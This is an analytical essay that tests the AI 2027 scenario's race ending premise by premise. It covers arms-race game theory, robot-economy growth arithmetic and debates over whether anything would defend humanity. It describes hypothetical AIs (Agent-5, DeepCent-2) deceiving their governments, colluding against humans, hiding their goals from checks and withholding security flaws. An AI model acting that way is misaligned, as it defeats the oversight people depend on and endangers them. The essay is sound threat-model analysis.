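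*AI 2027* does not say whether China was really building these weapons when Agent-5 first warned about them. But each government acts on its own AI's warning and so makes the other side's warning true. By 2029, both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before the drones are noticed, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and missiles that are harder to intercept.

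Cooperation between the two AIs makes the race safer for them. In a genuine arms race, one country might attack, and a war could destroy data centres and chip factories that both AIs need. Cooperation also helps keep both governments racing. The Chinese leader offered a pause in November 2027, and he might offer another if his advisers told him it was safe.

### An honest security dilemma

The race could easily have started without the agreement. In a *security dilemma*, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another country less secure. The other responds in kind, and both may end up worse off, even if neither is aggressive or dishonest.

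Suppose the United States and China can each keep humans in control of their weapons or hand control to AI. The table lists each outcome's value to the United States first, then to China.

| | China keeps humans in control | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps humans in control | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US automates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if neither automates. But a country that keeps humans in control while the other automates risks defeat, which has a value of 0 in the table. If American officials think China will automate with probability p, keeping humans in control is worth 4(1 − p) to them. Automating is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, which is higher when p is above one third.

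Officials who put p, the chance that China is building the weapons, at 20% would keep humans in control, because they value that at 3.2 and automating at 2.8. If Agent-5's warning raised p to 50%, keeping humans in control would be worth 2 and automating 2.5, so they would automate. Agent-5 therefore does not have to convince them that China is *probably* building the weapons. The same is true in Beijing, and once both countries start automating, each has good evidence for its fears about the other.

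Officials who already put p at 40% would automate even if no AI warned them. Something similar has happened before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

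Human analysts make an argument like Agent-5's today. In *Defining Autonomy*, two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies urge the American military to start experimenting with autonomy now, partly because "Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Yet earlier in the paper they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on individual drones, and that Russia has come closest. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the researchers use the more alarming one to support their recommendation. They recommend much less than Agent-5 wants, since the experiments would take place in exercises that the United States controls.

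For starting the arms race, then, the AIs' agreement is a story detail. Two completely honest AIs could have given the same warnings.

Some changes to the table would make the step work. For example, if the United States valued being the only country to automate at 5 instead of 3, it would automate regardless of what it expected China to do. This fits the President's behaviour in November, when he turned down a pause because America was winning. Reassuring him about China's intentions would not have changed his decision.

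The other change is to how much officials trust the AI. Suppose American officials thought there was a 10% chance that their own AI would turn the weapons on them, and valued that outcome at −20. Automating would then be worth 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 if China kept humans in control, and 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 if China automated too. Keeping humans in control would be better in both cases. An arms race is therefore a reason to arm an AI only for people who already trust it, or who think defeat would be nearly as bad as losing control to it. Even if officials fear China, the argument still needs premise 2, that they trust the AI.

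### What each side could find out for itself

Agent-5's warning would be less effective if officials could check it. Suppose they put p, the probability of Chinese automation, at 50%, and an independent source that never raises false alarms would detect such automation 80% of the time. If that source found nothing, p would fall to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, and the officials would keep humans in control. If the source would detect it only 20% of the time, finding nothing would lower p only to 44%, and they would still automate.

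Satellites would find the new zones quickly. Even a think tank can use commercial images to follow Chinese construction, as CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) shows with two new communications facilities at China's base in Djibouti. But satellites could not easily show whether a drone waits for a person's approval, because that depends on software. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the most important autonomy is in the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones.

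Spies could do better, because an officer on a Chinese base would know whether commanders still approved each strike. In the story, Chinese spies have already stolen one of OpenBrain's models, so secrets do leak. But spies' reports go to analysts, and by 2028 American analysts presumably use Agent-5 too. The Pentagon already moved in that direction in March 2026, when it made Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps select targets, an official long-term programme. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported a trial of AI for classifying military information. An AI that decides how secret a document is can also affect who gets to read it.

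US allies may be the best check on Agent-5's claims in the story. The United States has shown them only obsolete models, and they are furious when they find out in October 2027. European governments would therefore have a strong motive to challenge those claims, and their intelligence services would not depend on Agent-5, at least until its public release in mid-2028. *AI 2027* describes the rest of the world watching the build-up in horror but does not mention any ally offering Washington a different assessment.

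A hotline is less useful for this purpose. A Chinese general would deny that China was building a first-strike weapon even if it was, so the Americans would learn little from a denial. They might learn more by comparing the two AIs' briefings, but each side would then have to show its enemy secret assessments. Hotlines are better suited to accidents. A text from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation.

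Inspectors could examine the software and watch tests, so they would be much more likely than satellites to detect automation. But they would need both governments' consent. In the story, international monitors appear only in 2029, when the countries replace their AIs.

All these sources would help most in the first few months. After that, accurate reports from satellites, spies and inspectors would confirm that the other country was arming, but would probably not reveal that the two AIs were cooperating. The race is therefore easier to start if each military depends on its own AI for information, but it does not require that dependence.

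### The political case for the zones

Governments create the zones to speed up military production, and *AI 2027* compares this to the Second World War, when countries switched from making cars to making planes and tanks. A zone is easier to defend politically than nationwide deregulation, because the usual rules still apply elsewhere. Many people also benefit, including investors, the well-paid workers and buyers of the consumer goods that some of the factories make.

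China has a head start with such zones. In the story, it creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in 2026 for DeepCent's new data centre. In reality, it began setting up special economic zones in 1980, including one in Shenzhen, to attract foreign investment.

A government could waive regulations in a zone without letting an AI plan its economy. For example, it could drop environmental reviews and still require human engineers to approve every factory. But Agent-5's designs are generations ahead of existing ones, so engineers would need a long time to understand them. If China is building in the meantime, even a month of review looks like too long a delay. The arms race therefore explains why nobody insists on checking the plans better than it explains why anyone wants the factories.

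Local opponents could still sue, but American judges tend to defer to the government on national security, which is another advantage of justifying the zones on military grounds. Even so, AI 2027 makes the process look very easy. In its story, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, so disputes over land, water and power lines would have to end within months.

### Military AI and AI infrastructure in 2026

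American policy on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive sets conditions for weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", but does not ban them. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued by the White House in June 2026, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

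The memorandum justifies faster adoption of AI partly by what other countries are doing. It says that competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It orders intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI and calls for sharing their findings with allies where appropriate. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct what they do, and requires agencies to buy models from several suppliers. In the race ending, a second supplier might have given officials another AI to check Agent-5's warning.

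Another provision could make a system like Agent-5 harder to stop. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI that troops depend on unless the government approves. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind. But if OpenBrain's researchers found proof that Agent-5 was misaligned, they could not shut down the military's copies on their own.

At least one supplier has tried to set limits. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give it unrestricted access to its Claude models, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. Anthropic cited concerns about fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'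 *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Congress might impose limits instead. A Senate committee has approved rules for military AI and autonomous weapons, but the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the legislation's final passage as uncertain.

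The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million. According to CSIS, the budget request for 2027 is about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. The Pentagon also plans to bring its drone programmes under a single Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027. In the story, OpenBrain's Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4 that same month. A new command needs legislation, but if Congress does not pass any, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

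In *AI 2027*, slow procurement still limits the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026. The real Pentagon seems to have moved faster in this respect. But no military has put a single AI in charge of its weapons, and buying large numbers of drones does not commit a military to doing so.

AI infrastructure already gets some special treatment. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and offer them federal land, including sites on military bases. NSPM-11 adds a plan for secure computing facilities. As in the scenario's zones, the government is relaxing rules in the name of competition, but these measures mainly concern data centres and their power supply, and people still do the planning.

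China's position on autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. In a 2018 position paper for United Nations talks, China limited the term "lethal autonomous weapons" to systems with five features. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so the definition excludes almost any weapon with an off switch.

US–China diplomacy on AI has moved quickly since the two presidents discussed the subject at a summit in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up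 AI safety channel* reported that the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

In November the presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave more than one version of their agreement, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no *major* operation should begin without a human involved. Under the second, weaker version, a general could approve an operation and let software choose every target. That software would fit the Pentagon's description of an autonomous weapon. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

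An agreement like this could prevent the step in the story if inspectors enforced it. Without inspectors, each side may expect the other to break it. Bessent himself argued in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Factories without an arms race

Commercial demand might give AIs the same factories. Companies face a version of the security dilemma, because if one manufacturer lets Agent-5 design and run its plants, its competitors must do the same or lose their customers. Agent-5 becomes available to the public in mid-2028, and its designs are far better than anyone else's, so investors would have reason to fund these factories even without a Chinese threat.

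The zones keep spreading after the United States and China end their arms build-up in 2029. By then the early investors are trillionaires, and *AI 2027* says that new zones are "not a hard sell". In 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live, partly because so much money is at stake. If profit can justify expansion after the arms race, it could probably have justified the first zones too. Governments might also waive regulations to promote jobs and growth, as China did in 1980.

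Commerce would probably be slower, because companies would have to get permits, settle lawsuits and buy land from people who did not want to sell. If permits took two years, construction of a factory planned in mid-2028 would not begin until mid-2030, when the killing takes place in the story. That would postpone the danger and give people more time to discover that something was wrong. Different companies might also use different AIs, but if they all used copies of Agent-5, separate ownership would offer little protection, because one AI would run all the plants.

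The weapons are harder to explain without military competition, but the competitor need not be China. The CSIS researchers take most of their examples from Russia and Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions and a single attack drone typically needs three to six people. Armies have a strong reason to reduce that number even if no rival is ahead of them, and doing so also helps protect their personnel. When Iran shot down an American fighter in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the crew of two.

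An army would want more robots to save labour and lives, but it could do that while still requiring a person to approve each attack. The arms race matters most to the story because it gives the army a reason to drop that requirement, since waiting for a human could mean losing to a faster enemy. Without the arms race, Agent-5 could still make weapons in commercial factories, because a plant that builds delivery drones can build armed ones. But it would have to hide the weapons from inspectors and customers, and the existing armed forces would still take orders from people.

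## How fast a robot economy could grow

Agent-5 still depends on people at first after it gets factories in 2028, because the factories need steel, chips and electricity from an economy that people operate. Premise 4 becomes true only when the zones can keep running without that economy. The timing depends on how fast the zones grow and what they can make for themselves.

### How the zones grow

In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AIs design robots that are better and cheaper than existing ones, and convert existing factories to mass-produce them. The robots help build new factories, which make more advanced robots, which build even better factories. Some of the output is weapons and consumer goods, but most is used to expand production. The zones also make huge numbers of mining machines and solar panels in advance, because they will need their own sources of raw materials and energy by the time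 they are as large as the human economy.

By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. If they had to supply themselves with everything, their economy would double in about a year. Trade speeds up this growth, because a zone that can buy motors and steel does not have to build motor factories and steel mills first. This advantage shrinks as the zones outgrow their suppliers.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors use several reference points to suggest how quickly a robot economy could double. The human economy takes about 20 years to double, though fast-growing countries such as China have sometimes done it in under ten. A car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might copy itself about as quickly. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. The most extreme example is an artificial alga that doubles twice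 a day and covers the oceans in two months. This is arithmetically possible, since a single cell a hundredth of a millimetre across would need about 82 doublings, or 41 days, to cover the oceans if it never ran out of nutrients.

AI 2027 describes the growth of a robot economy as hard to predict, and compares the task to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to make its own weight in cars. In its scenario, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (about 32 times) over a few years.

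The car factory comparison is weaker than it looks because the factory assembles parts that other factories made from materials that other companies mined, and the factory's weight doesn't include those suppliers. A robot economy without human help would have to copy the suppliers too.

### Forethought's model of an industrial explosion

*AI 2027* basically agrees with the section on this subject in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought. Forethought calls growth in which machines build more machines an "industrial explosion." In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases: first AIs direct human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. The zones of 2028 are in the first phase, but premise 4 needs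 the second.

Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with the physicist Damon Binder, describes his estimate of the speed of the second phase, which includes the suppliers. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into trucks and how many trucks the steel industry uses. From these he estimates how fast a whole set of industries could expand if it made everything it needed. Assuming that labour is free, he gets roughly one doubling a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

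Free labour speeds growth because people otherwise consume much of what an economy produces. Suppose machines worth 100 produce 100 a year, after replacing the materials they use and the parts they wear out. If people consume 80 of that, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year and doubles in just under four years. If robots do all the work and people consume nothing, all 100 can go into new machines, and the stock doubles in one year. Zones that put 60 into new machines and 40 into weapons and consumer goods would take nearly 18 months to double their stock.

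Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources. Some readers of *The industrial explosion*, a Forethought article on the same model, thought its estimates were too cautious. One asked why biological growth rates should be an upper limit for robots, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design. Another passed on a complaint that the estimate for the first phase assumes a bell curve of worker quality. If the best workers are instead many times better than average, AI direction could raise output by much more than estimated.

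*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, is more sceptical of biology as a guide. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast but is only weak evidence about factories. Epoch AI would rather see people choose a specific technology, state what the AI can do, and work out how long the job would take. The only public example it could think of was also by Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks.

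This is better evidence than fruit flies, but it covers only one industry. If solar capacity doubled every six weeks and chip production doubled every year, after a year there would be about 400 times as many panels but only twice as many chips. An economy that needed both in fixed proportions would only have doubled.

### Eighteen months of doubling

The killing comes 18 months after the end of 2028. The table below assumes the zones start at a million robots a month and grow steadily. The middle row divides the human economy's 20-year doubling time by 31.6, which is the scenario's 1.5 orders of magnitude.

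| Doubling time | Growth in monthly output by mid-2030 | Robots added |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.8 times | 32 million |
| 7.6 months | 5.2 times | 46 million |
| Six weeks | About 8,000 times | 16 billion |

In the story, robots and factories have filled "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030. Working out which growth rate fits requires a rough estimate of the zones' area. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoid robots a year per square foot, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making a million robots a month would take about 12.4 square kilometres of factory floor. If suppliers, mines and power plants bring the total to 100 times as much, it would be about 1,240 square kilometres.

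Growth of 5.2 times would bring the zones to about 6,400 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware and less than 0.002% of the ocean. To fill a tenth of the ocean by the end of February 2030, they would have to grow about 29,000-fold in 14 months, doubling about every four weeks. The guess about suppliers hardly affects this result. If the zones started ten times as large, they would still have to double about every five weeks.

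So the picture of the ocean fits the much faster rate that AI 2027 says robots might "eventually" reach, not either of the scenario's main growth figures. The doubling time could shrink along the way, but it would have to shrink very sharply. If the first doubling took 7.6 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, output would grow only about 13-fold in those 14 months. About five weeks later, the calculation would give infinite output, so something would have to stop the trend.

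In the plot, Consensus-1 asks to expand into the areas where people live because the ocean is full. At one doubling every 7.6 months, the zones would not fill a tenth of the ocean until 2038, and at one a year not until 2043. But an AI could want human land much earlier, for its ore, ports or power lines. Premise 4 does not mention the ocean, and by the deletion test the full ocean is a story detail there. It matters only for premise 7, where the lack of space is supposed to give the AI a reason to kill.

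### The first million a month

The least likely growth in the story happens before the table begins. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 64,000, which the zones could make in two days in late 2028. They don't expect the pace to last, because output is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They project output of about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027.

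A million robots a month is 12 million a year, 60 times that projection. If the zones open in mid-2028, when the trend would have reached about 320,000 a year, output has to grow 38-fold in six months, or double every five weeks. After demand jumped in the Second World War, American tank production grew only about 4.5-fold a year and fighter production 2.8-fold.

The comparison depends on what counts as a robot. In 2025 the world made about 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones, or about four million machines a month in total. The scenario's zones make a variety of robots, not only humanoids, so some of their million a month might be easy to produce. But the argument depends on machines that can replace human workers, including those who build factories, and vacuum cleaners can't do that.

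Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if demand for such robots became nearly unlimited at the end of 2027. They think that three years later the world could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. They find 5–10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. On these estimates, the zones would reach their output of 12 million a year at least two years later than in the scenario.

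Factories would cause some of the delay. New ones take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. An American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months, so the scenario is right to start with conversions. Even so, a conversion begun in mid-2028 would finish at the end of that year at the earliest. The floor space and staff needed would be fairly modest. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000–120,000 to run them.

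The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry uses them. The zones would need 24 times as many. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible by 2030, because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the extreme precision of chipmaking.

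However, they assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots. The scenario relies on both superintelligent management and robot labour. There would be too few robots to help much during the first six months, so nearly all the extra speed would have to come from better designs and management. A superintelligence might design a robot with far fewer reducers, or get a production line working in weeks instead of months. That could mean production reaches a million robots a month before 2030, but the end of 2028 still looks too early.

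How soon an AI could provide such help is also uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander distinguishes human-level AI from an AI that could fit a century of technological progress into a year if it had its own labs and factories. One reason he gives for a gap between the two milestones is that the available training data make it easier to improve an AI within the human range than beyond it.

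### Haulage, waiting and power

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) criticises this part of the scenario most directly. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that superintelligence is possible. But he thinks people who predict extinction treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough program can hack, and imagine an AI duplicating the world's supply chains overnight. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however intelligent the planner. He also doubts that an AI could prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed.

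In the scenario, the zones take over existing factories and then need months for each doubling, so supply chains are not copied overnight. Whether transport would stop this growth depends on how much the zones have to move. If a robot weighs 70 kilograms, 12 million robots would weigh 840,000 tonnes, about as much as 560,000 cars. Their factories would weigh much more, but industry already moves loads on that scale. To cover a tenth of the ocean with equipment weighing only 10 kilograms per square metre, the zones would need 360 billion tonnes, or about 44 tonnes for every person on Earth. It is hard to believe that they could move that much within 14 months.

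Binder does not think a scarcity of raw materials would be a hard barrier to growth. This answers only part of Kaveh's objection, because a metal can be plentiful in the ground and still take years to mine, refine and deliver.

George Hotz, whose company comma sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, objects to the speed for a different reason. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, a July 2026 post on his blog (geohot, 2026), he lists what goes wrong in manufacturing: suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the oven. He considers these problems manageable, but says that human speed usually isn't what causes the delay. A cargo ship from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make in a plant where people do very little.

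Delays like these are compatible with one doubling a year but not with one every six weeks. If the zones grow continuously at a rate g, and a new factory takes a time D to build, each existing factory must produce g × e^(gD) times its own worth in new factories every year. Suppose D is six months, the fast end of the range for China:

- To double every year, a factory must produce its own worth about once a year, which is close to the car-factory comparison.
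- To double every 7.6 months, it must do so about 1.9 times a year.
- To double every six weeks, it must do so about 120 times a year, or once every three days.

Doubling in six weeks would therefore be nearly impossible unless new factories took weeks to build. The three months it takes to make a chip have a similar effect. A chip plant has to start 19% more chips than it finishes if production doubles every year, but 4.5 times as many if it doubles every six weeks, so in the faster case most of the equipment for future production must already be in place.

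Hotz also asks whether anyone has considered the barnacles that would grow on a data centre in the ocean. Binder's partial answer is that a fast-growing economy is better off with cheap, disposable infrastructure. If the zones double in size every year, they are eight times as large after three years, and replacing a ruined data centre then takes an eighth of the share of their capacity that building it took. They could often accept machines that wear out quickly, though this wouldn't help with a part that fails after 20 minutes.

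Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs an industrial start-up, thinks that even a superintelligence would run short of chips, power, heavy machinery and permits. In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), he points out that building a bulldozer factory requires bulldozers. This is mainly a reason to expect a slow start, because the world already has many bulldozers, and in the story the zones have the money to buy them and governments that waive the permits.

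Electricity would seriously limit growth only at the fastest rate. If each robot uses 500 watts on average, 46 million robots need 23 gigawatts, less than the 38 gigawatts that the scenario gives for all the world's AI in 2026. Factories and mines would need more, but the zones could build their own solar plants instead of waiting for grid connections. Sixteen billion robots would need about 8,000 gigawatts, six times the scenario's figure for total US generating capacity.

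### Enough robots to do without people

Premise 4 requires only enough robots to run the power stations, the chip factories and the suppliers of both after people stop helping. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* likewise says that an AI would need full control of an automated chain of AI production, starting with mining, to survive exterminating humanity. It judges that the rise of the robots is still some way off.

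Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, which gives a rough idea of how many robots it would take to replace those people. Suppose it takes 40 million people, each working 40 hours a week. A robot working 20 hours a day, every day, would put in 3.5 times as many hours as one person. If robots were as good as people at every task, about 11.4 million would be enough. Zones that made a million robots a month would have that many before the end of 2029, even if output never grew.

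If each robot could replace only one person, the zones would need 40 million robots. At constant output, they would have that many in the spring of 2032. With one doubling a year, they would have them around September 2030, shortly after the killing in the story, and with a doubling every 7.6 months, around the end of May 2030. On these less generous assumptions, the growth rate determines whether Consensus-1 would have enough robots to act in mid-2030. A cautious AI could wait two more years, by which time even constant output would have produced enough.

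Slower factories would make premise 4 take even longer to come true, but neither they nor haulage nor reducers would prevent it from eventually doing so. At the 5–10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030, making 11.4 million would take one to two and a half years.

The robots' lack of skill is a more serious obstacle than their number. Timothy B. Lee doubts that machines can replace people, because there are small jobs they can't finish alone and some knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Building a million more robots a month would solve neither problem unless some of them could learn to do an experienced technician's work. If none could repair the machines in a chip factory, the AI would still need the people who can.

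## Why no other AI defends humanity

An AI with enough capable robots doesn't need people, but a second AI of similar strength could still protect them. It might expose the first AI's plans, secure the computers people rely on, or command forces of its own. Premise 5 of the argument is that no such AI takes the humans' side. In the race ending, the only obvious candidate is China's DeepCent-2, which makes a deal with Agent-5 instead.

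### The agreement of 2028

In early 2028 DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman, well behind Agent-5. But according to *AI 2027*, only DeepCent-2 really understands what Agent-5 is up to, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

The story doesn't explain what DeepCent-2, the weaker AI, has to offer. It might offer silence, since it could warn the Chinese leader, who was already frightened enough in November to ask for a pause. It might also offer to avoid a war. Suppose Agent-5 would win a war 80% of the time, and the war would destroy a quarter of everything at stake. Agent-5 could then expect to get 60% of the total by fighting, and DeepCent-2 could expect 15%. Both would do better under any split that gives each of them more than that, which leaves 25% to bargain over.

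Either AI might still break the agreement later if it became strong enough to win easily. AI 2027 doesn't explain what prevents this during 2028. In 2029 the AIs remove the danger by replacing themselves.

### Swapping the hardware

After much debate, with AIs advising both sides, the United States and China agree in 2029 to end their arms build-up. The AIs propose the main provision, under which both countries will replace their current AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be helping America, China and everyone else flourish. The two AIs also design the hardware it runs on.

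In a treaty of this kind, two rivals who don't trust each other design a superintelligence to carry out their compromise. Nobody can do this today, but anyone who could reliably give an AI chosen goals could make a treaty its goal. The new AI then replaces both of the old ones, so neither rival controls the machines any more and neither can go back on the deal.

The changeover is the risky part, so both sides replace their hardware gradually and watch each other. Suppose each country has 100 equally powerful data centres, and each has converted 30 when Agent-5 breaks the agreement. Agent-5 would have 70 data centres against 130, made up of the 30 American ones already running Consensus-1 and all 100 Chinese ones. If it waited until each side had converted 90, it would have 10 against 190. Cheating in secret also gets harder. Either side could hide a few data centres running its old AI, but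 once most of its chips run Consensus-1, the new AI will use them to search for the hidden data centres.

This is less reassuring if one side starts with far more chips. In the scenario, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, and China has 10%. If those shares still held and Agent-5 ran on all the American chips, it would outnumber its opponents until the Americans had replaced 43% of their chips. DeepCent-2 would therefore want the Americans to convert first. But chips aren't the only source of strength, and by 2029 China has a large army of drones.

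### Why the monitors see a peace deal

International monitors watch the Americans replace their chips in a public ceremony. They can confirm that the old chips are gone and that the new ones run Consensus-1, and they are right that the arms race has ended.

Humans can't tell what goals Consensus-1 has. By November 2027, Agent-5 had worked out how to give a successor the goals it chose, but humans never learned to do this or to check whether someone else had. The two AIs can therefore verify that Consensus-1 has the goals they agreed on, while humans can verify only the hardware. Those goals are a compromise between the two AIs' own misaligned goals.

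The governments also have good reasons to want the treaty. It addresses the obvious danger, a war between two drone armies, and rids each side of an enemy AI it fears. An official who objected would seem to be arguing for the arms race.

Premise 5 doesn't depend on the treaty, because humans have had no defender since the 2028 agreement. But until the swap, the two AIs might still have fallen out, and the loser might have asked humans for help. After the swap, no strong rival is left to do so.

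### Buterin's objection

The most detailed case that humans could have other defenders is Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but sets that dispute aside. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The scenario also has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argues that a civilisation capable of this should be much harder to attack.

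Buterin thinks better biological defences could prevent the clean victory that Consensus-1 wins in the story. They would work only if three conditions held:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security in different places, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
- Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once.
- It doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

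He thinks the first condition depends on choices governments will make over the next few years. They could all buy security systems from one company, or they could use locally developed and open-source technology. Many pessimists treat the other two conditions as hopeless, but he disagrees.

Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the long run. A superintelligent bug finder would reveal many flaws to an attacker who alone had it, but if everyone had one, developers would fix those flaws before releasing their code. Some bugs would survive because people's intentions are hard to specify, or because nobody bothers to perfect unimportant software, but he doesn't think either reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He also wants hardware that buyers can verify. His evidence includes a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, though this is rough because it comes from a survey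 by an AI research tool. He argues more convincingly that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes.

But Agent-5 might not write secure code for anyone else, even though it can. If a government got its bug finder from OpenBrain, the tool might find every flaw except the ones Agent-5 planned to use.

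Buterin wants people to resist persuasion by getting information from many sources and having an AI on their own devices that is explicitly loyal to them. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. With a loyal AI, people facing a superintelligent persuader would have the help of a "slightly less" superintelligent analyst.

He admits that getting everyone to use such an AI in time would be very hard. But it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have one, and in his experience many such people already consult several AIs. An AI much less intelligent than Agent-5 could have noticed the three arguments missing from the deputy energy secretary's briefing, as long as it was honest, well informed and independent.

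Buterin concludes that making one AI dominant is dangerous, even if its builders mean well, because nobody could respond if that AI were misaligned. He therefore wants capable AI to spread more widely, though he also favours slowing the development of superintelligence and doesn't think open-source developers should speed up frontier AI development.

### Who would build the loyal AI?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answers the essay and agrees that nobody should assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward. But he points out that humanity in the race ending never learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. A university or small company might find a method in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and Agent-5 could obstruct the work through regulation or distractions. DeepCent might have an AI strong enough to check Agent-5, but that AI is also misaligned, and American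 leaders wouldn't trust it.

OpenBrain's American competitors are a more promising source of an AI that would defend humanity. In August 2027 they hold about half of the world's AI computing power, more than OpenBrain and DeepCent combined. The race ending doesn't mention what happens to them. Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy, merge with or crush the rest. The White House already has a plan to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened. So although new medicines and other inventions appear, nearly all of them come from misaligned AIs. This answers Buterin's charge of inconsistency, although the scenario would be more convincing if it showed the mergers.

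Lifland thinks whether humans learn to test an AI's loyalty by 2028 matters more than whether they can build a loyal one. Agent-5 would have to hide what it knows about its own workings for a long time. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but having to do so might seriously constrain an AI that was only somewhat superhuman.

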